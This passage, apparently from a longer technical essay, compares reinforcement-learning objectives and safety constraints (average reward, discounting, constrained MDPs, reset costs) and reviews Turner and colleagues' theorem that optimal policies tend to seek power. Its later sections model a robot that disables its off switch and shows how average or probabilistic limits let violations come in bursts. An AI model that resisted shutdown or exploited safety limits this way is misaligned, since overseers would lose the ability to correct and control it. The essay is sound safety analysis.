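| Blackwell | Careful (for every γ) | Careful (for γ above 0.999001) | Invest (for γ above about 1 − 10⁻⁹) |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | Careful (99, −901) | Gamble (99, 108.01) | Careful (99, −999,901) |
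| Weighted sum, λ = 0.01 | Careful (0.9999, 0.8999) | Careful (0.9999, 0.9909) | Careful (0.9999, −99.0) |
| Discounted, γ = 0.999998 | Careful (491,200, 490,200) | Careful (491,200, 486,300) | Careful (491,200, −508,300) |

The weighted sum puts 1% of its weight on the discounted part, with γ = 0.99, and 99% on the gain. The discount factor in the last row comes from Reinhardt and colleagues, who assume a 70% chance that their hourly industrial process lasts 20 years.

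Only the objectives in the last two rows rank the careful action higher in every column, and this result depends on the numbers in the example. If the gamble had a payoff of 10 million, both would rank the gamble higher.

### How long does the harm last?

The −1000 appears on a single step, but the damage it represents may last much longer. Suppose the reckless robot breaks a window. If the designer subtracts 1000 from the reward once, the robot's gain is still 1. The designer could instead add a state in which the window is broken and subtract 0.1 from the reward on each step until someone mends it. The gain is then 0.9 if nobody ever mends it. If someone mends it after N steps, the total loss is 0.1N and the gain is 1, however large N is.

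Penalizing lasting harm on every step makes the gain depend on that harm, but gives it unlimited weight. An agent would accept any finite loss to avoid a permanent scratch with a penalty of 0.000001 per step.

Harm that happens once for each agent can recur for its operator. If a company switches on a new robot every 1,000 steps and each one is reckless once, the company loses 1 per step on average for as long as it keeps adding robots. Each robot still has a gain of 1, so this recurring loss appears only in a model of the whole fleet.

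Baumann and colleagues point out that an MDP can contain bad recurrent classes and still be manageable if every state is escapable, meaning that the agent can leave it and reach the best recurrent class. But an agent that can recover may still have done harm, since a robot can injure someone and end up in an escapable state.

### A safety limit can miss the same losses

Designers often take harm out of the reward and limit it separately. In a constrained MDP, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent may use only policies that keep the cost within a limit. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the version that limits the long-run average cost per step.

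Suppose the cost is 1 whenever the robot breaks a safety rule, and the limit is 0.01 violations per step. A robot that breaks the rule on each of its first 10,000 steps and never again has an average cost of 10,000/T after T steps. This falls to 0.01 after a million steps and tends to 0, so the robot satisfies the limit and would satisfy even a limit of 0. Average cost ignores finite totals for the same reason average reward does. If the reckless action counts as one violation, its average cost is 0, and it still ties with the careful action.

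An average limit is suitable when only the rate matters. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) mentions a wireless transmitter that minimizes its average power use subject to a limit on average delay. An average limit is suitable here because no single late packet is a disaster.

They study agents that learn under such limits and measure the total excess over the limit, which for the robot is the number of violations minus 0.01T. Their algorithm keeps this excess to the order of √T with high probability. They say this is the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, when regret must also stay low. If the constant multiplying √T were 1, the robot could break the rule 11,000 times in its first million steps, 1,000 more than the limit allows.

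The excess works like an account balance, because steps without violations earn credit. The algorithm adds this balance to the state and penalizes a violation only when it pushes the account further into debt. After a million steps without a violation, the robot could therefore break the rule about 10,000 times in a row without penalty.

Yu and colleagues also note that a constrained problem may have no optimal stationary policy, even if it is weakly communicating. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 per step in slow mode and 2 in fast mode, every fast step is a violation, and each change of mode subtracts 1 from the reward. With a limit of 0.01 violations per step on average, the highest possible gain is 1.01, from running fast 1% of the time. A stationary policy that uses both modes earns less because it keeps losing reward by changing between them. The machine can reach 1.01 by running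 fast for 1 step and slow for 99, then fast for 2 and slow for 198, and so on, but the violations then come in ever longer bursts.

A limit on discounted cost instead allows violations that come late enough. With γ = 0.99, a robot that behaves well for 1,000 steps and then breaks the rule on every step has a discounted total cost of only about 0.004, although its long-run average cost is 1.

### Stricter limits

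Other limits apply to the total number of violations, the probability of any violation, or every step separately. The table compares them on three patterns:

- Early burst: the robot breaks the rule on its first 10,000 steps and never again.
- Steady trickle: it breaks the rule once every 1,000 steps forever.
- Rare disaster: it has a 1% chance of causing 10,000 violations, and otherwise causes none.

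| Limit | Early burst | Steady trickle | Rare disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of at most 0.01 per step | Allowed (0) | Allowed (0.001) | Allowed (0) |
| Expected total of at most 100 | Excluded (10,000) | Excluded (infinite) | Allowed (100) |
| Probability of any violation at most 1% | Excluded (100%) | Excluded (100%) | Allowed (1%) |
| No violation at any step | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

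*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires every policy that the learner tries to have an expected total cost of at most d per run. It proves that, with high probability, they all do, but notes that a single run can still cost more than d. *SteinGate* (2026) objects that a policy can cause rare catastrophes and still meet such a limit, because many safe runs lower the average. Both papers use runs of a fixed length. If the robot starts a new run whenever one ends, a limit of 100 violations per 10,000-step run allows an average of 0.01 violations per step forever, though it still excludes the early burst.

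*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) limits the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold. A limit of 0.1% on the chance of more than 100 violations would exclude the rare disaster. Such limits are harder to learn to satisfy because they depend on the probability of a rare event rather than an average.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to turn a limit on the probability of any unsafe step into a limit on expected total cost over a fixed horizon. Suppose the run has N steps and the designer accepts a risk of δ. Each unsafe step costs 1 − δ/N and each safe step costs −δ/N, so the total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the expected total cost is at most 0, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed that expected number,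 so it is also at most δ.

For a risk of 1% over 1,000 steps, the limit is an average of 0.00001 unsafe steps per step. An average limit can therefore exclude a single disaster if it is strict enough and covers a finite period. It can also be stricter than necessary. A robot with a 0.1% chance of spending 100 steps in danger has an expected 0.1 unsafe steps, ten times the 0.01 that the limit allows over 1,000 steps, although its risk is only a tenth of what the designer accepts.

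Over an infinite horizon, any fixed risk per step eventually leads to a violation, and lowering the risk only delays it. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) reports that researchers have paid much less attention to limits over an infinite horizon, and that computing a policy without overly cautious approximations is still an open challenge. One approach is to show that the system safely reaches a set of states that it never leaves. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) uses this approach to derive its guarantee from a finite number of samples.

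A limit on the probability of a violation can also encourage violations. Once a run contains one, further violations in that run don't raise the probability, so the limit no longer discourages them. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) reports that controllers sometimes force a violation because it lowers their operating cost. In its simplest test environment, unsafe runs under a standard controller cost 0.96 on average, compared with 16.38 for safe runs. When the controller instead optimized only the cost of safe runs, as the paper proposes, unsafe runs cost 6.85 and safe runs 16.23, so a violation saved less.

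The strictest limit requires the state to stay in a safe region at all times, as in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Reinhardt and colleagues express such a limit as an infinite penalty for leaving the region. An infinite penalty stays infinite when divided by the number of steps, T, so it changes even the long-run average. But it also rules out any action with a nonzero chance of a violation. If every available action carries some risk, every policy has an infinite expected penalty, and the criterion ranks them all equally.

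A practical compromise is to check the risk before each action. The method in *RECREG* (2026) estimates the probability that the agent will reach an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps if it takes the proposed action and then switches to a backup policy designed for safety. It allows the action only if this probability is below a threshold. This check would block the robot's gamble, whatever its immediate payoff, if Trap counted as unsafe and the threshold were below 1%.

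### Is a fall the end?

The designer's model also determines whether an accident affects the gain. Suppose a walking robot has two gaits. The slow gait gives a reward of 1 per step and never leads to a fall. The fast gait gives a reward of 2 per step, with a 1% chance of a fall at each step.

For the same robot on the same floor, the better gait depends on what happens after a fall. If the robot stays down forever and earns nothing, the fast gait has a gain of 0 and the slow gait is better. If someone immediately puts the robot back on its feet at a cost of c, the fast gait has a gain of 2 − c/100. That is 2 if resets are free, 1.9 if they cost 10 and 1 if they cost 100, so the fast gait is better for any reset cost below 100.

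Hisaki and Ono (2024), in *RVI-SAC*, trained simulated robots to maximize average reward. A robot that fell and then earned nothing would have an average of 0, so they reset it after each fall and subtracted a penalty, called the reset cost, from its reward. An earlier method had used a fixed penalty of 100. Hisaki and Ono tried fixed penalties of 0, 10, 100, 250 and 500 on a four-legged robot called Ant, and 10 worked best.

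They then let the designer set a maximum long-run frequency of falls instead, and adjusted the reset cost automatically to meet it. In the two-gait example, a maximum of one fall per 1,000 steps would allow the fast gait 10% of the time. A designer may find a frequency easier to choose than a reset cost, but the maximum still applies only to a long-run average, so it doesn't restrict any finite number of falls.

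In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained some simulated robots on a task that reset the robot after each fall and continued, with a penalty of 10 per reset, and others on a task that ended at the first fall. They then ran all the trained policies in the continuing task for 10,000 steps. With the algorithm SAC, a humanoid robot from the first group fell about 164 times and one from the second group fell about once. The robot that fell more often also received more reward, about 8.0 per step compared with 6.2.

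In another experiment, they raised the penalty for a reset from 1 to 100. The same kind of humanoid then fell about 2 times instead of 215, and earned almost the same reward per step (7.61 instead of 7.64, excluding reset penalties). Most of the falls had therefore gained it almost nothing. Results were worse in other cases. With the algorithm DDPG, Ant's reward dropped from 7.1 to 4.6 per step, and the robot fell slightly more often.

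Wan and colleagues conclude that designers should treat the reset cost partly as a setting to tune for better learning. That is reasonable in a simulator, where a reset undoes all the damage. In the real world, resetting a robot that fell on someone doesn't undo the harm to that person, and a reset cost chosen to help the robot learn to walk won't necessarily reflect that harm.

They also chose their no-reset tests so that a robot could always recover. They left out Hopper, a one-legged robot that can't get up after a fall, and gave Ant's legs a wider range of movement so that it could right itself. These choices let them compare learning algorithms fairly, but the results don't show how the algorithms would handle permanent harm.

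### Shutdown as a place to end up

Switching an agent off permanently has the same structure as a fall with no reset. Suppose the operator presses the robot's off switch while it is in Work. The robot can comply and move to a new state, Off, where it earns 0 per step forever. Or it can disable the switch, losing c in reward once, and keep working.

Complying has a gain of 0 and resisting has a gain of 1, so a robot that maximizes the gain resists however large c is, and so does a bias-optimal or Blackwell-optimal one. The other objectives set a limit on what the robot will pay:

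| Objective | Highest cost worth paying to stay on |
| --- | --- |
| Gain, bias or Blackwell | No limit |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 99 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.01 | 9,999 |
| Total over 175,200 steps | 175,199 |

Rewarding the robot for being off solves the problem only if the reward rates for on and off match exactly. If Off gave 0.999 per step, the robot would still resist shutdown, whatever finite loss that took. At exactly 1 per step, the gains would tie, and a bias-optimal robot would comply because resisting would lose it c. At 1.001, it would accept any finite loss to get itself switched off. A designer who has to estimate the two rates can't count on matching them exactly.

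A temporary shutdown, by contrast, doesn't change the robot's gain. If the operator switches the robot off for 1,000 steps and then on again, it loses only 1,000 in total reward. A robot that maximizes gain therefore has no reason to resist the pause or to comply with it, while a bias-optimal robot would give up as much as 1,000 in reward to avoid it. But if the operator repeats the pause every 10,000 steps, the gain falls to 0.9, and the gain-maximizing robot would accept any finite loss of reward to disable the switch permanently.

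Limiting the average frequency of tampering would not help, because the robot needs to disable the switch only once. A rule against tampering at any step, or a limit on the total number of times, would work in this model. Both require the designer to list every way the robot can disable the switch.

### Do most reward functions favour survival?

In the example, we chose the rewards for Work and Off. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead study many reward functions in the same environment. They assume finitely many states and actions, an agent that can see the state, and rewards that depend only on the state.

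The same list of rewards can be assigned to the states in different orders, and each order gives a reward function. Here, a tendency holds for "most" reward functions if, for every list of rewards, at least as many orders support it as oppose it.

A policy's gain depends only on the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. Let D and D′ be two sets of these long-run patterns that the agent can reach. The main theorem has two conditions:

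1. D contains a copy of D′, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns D′ into part of D.
2. The patterns in D and D′ have no states in common with any other pattern that could be the unique optimum.

Under these conditions, D alone contains an optimal pattern for at least as many reward orders as D′ alone does. If D also has an extra pattern that could be the unique optimum, the reverse claim is false. Turner and colleagues summarize this by saying that average-optimal policies tend to end up in larger sets of patterns.

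A corollary is that if the agent can reach at least two states in which it can stay forever, then for most reward functions avoiding any particular one of them is at least as good as ending up there. For example, suppose the agent can settle in Off or in any of three other states, and all four have different rewards. The four rewards can be ordered in 24 ways, and Off has the highest in 6 of them. In the other 18, an average-optimal agent settles somewhere else. With 999 alternatives to Off, it would do so in 99.9% of the orders.

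Off is best in only 6 orders, as is each of the other three states. An agent can pass through an ordinary state on its way elsewhere, but it can never leave Off, so it must avoid entering Off to end up in any other state. Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown in many environments that represent shutdown as a terminal state.

The long-run average makes this result easier to prove because it ignores everything the agent gains or loses before settling. Turner and colleagues have a similar result for all discount factors, but it requires symmetries that are harder to find in practice. They leave open how the theorem extends to discount factors close to 1. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) later gave a quantitative version of the theorem's main claim.

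### Objections to the result

Some researchers, including Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker, have argued that fears of power-seeking machines come from treating them like people. Turner and colleagues reply that their proof does not assume human-like instincts. The tendency to seek power follows from the structure of the environment and the assumption that the agent acts optimally.

A harder objection is that "most" refers to a majority of permutations, which isn't a probability, because designers don't pick reward functions by shuffling rewards among states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They answer that it may be difficult to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. The theorem doesn't establish how difficult, but the off-switch example gives their claim some support, because the reward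 for Off had to match the reward for Work exactly.

The theorem also covers only optimal policies, while trained agents are rarely optimal and often can't see the full state of their environment. Irregular randomness can break the symmetry between D and D′. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalize, but say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

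The theorem also doesn't determine which actions the agent takes on the way. Turner and colleagues measure power by how well an agent could do, on average, across many possible reward functions. In one of their examples, an action leads to a state with more power (3/4 compared with 2/3) but has only a 1/3 probability of being optimal, so for most reward functions the agent would do better not to seek the extra power.

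"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" goes further than the theorem when it states that average-optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". That holds if the model treats shutdown as permanent, offers the agent something better that lasts forever, and includes an action that prevents shutdown. If the robot will eventually break down whatever it does, its long-run average reward is 0 whether or not it resists, so the criterion gives it no reason to resist.

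### Who trains agents on average reward?

Few of the systems in these studies maximize average reward. Hisaki and Ono write that most reinforcement learning methods that use neural networks maximize discounted reward. The average-reward exceptions they list are research algorithms tested mainly on simulated robots, and in one case on the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Their own method matched or beat SAC with SAC's best discount factor on five of six simulated robots.

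Wan and colleagues report average rewards, but the algorithms they tested maximize discounted totals. Those algorithms generally did much worse when the discount factor γ rose from 0.99 to 0.999. The algorithms improved when the researchers subtracted an estimate of the average reward from each reward, which makes learning easier but keeps the discounted objective.

None of these studies involves training a language model. In the work by Ayoub and colleagues described earlier, every policy has a gain of 0, so maximizing the gain would teach the model nothing. The results about average-optimal agents are therefore not evidence about how language-model agents behave when someone tries to switch them off.
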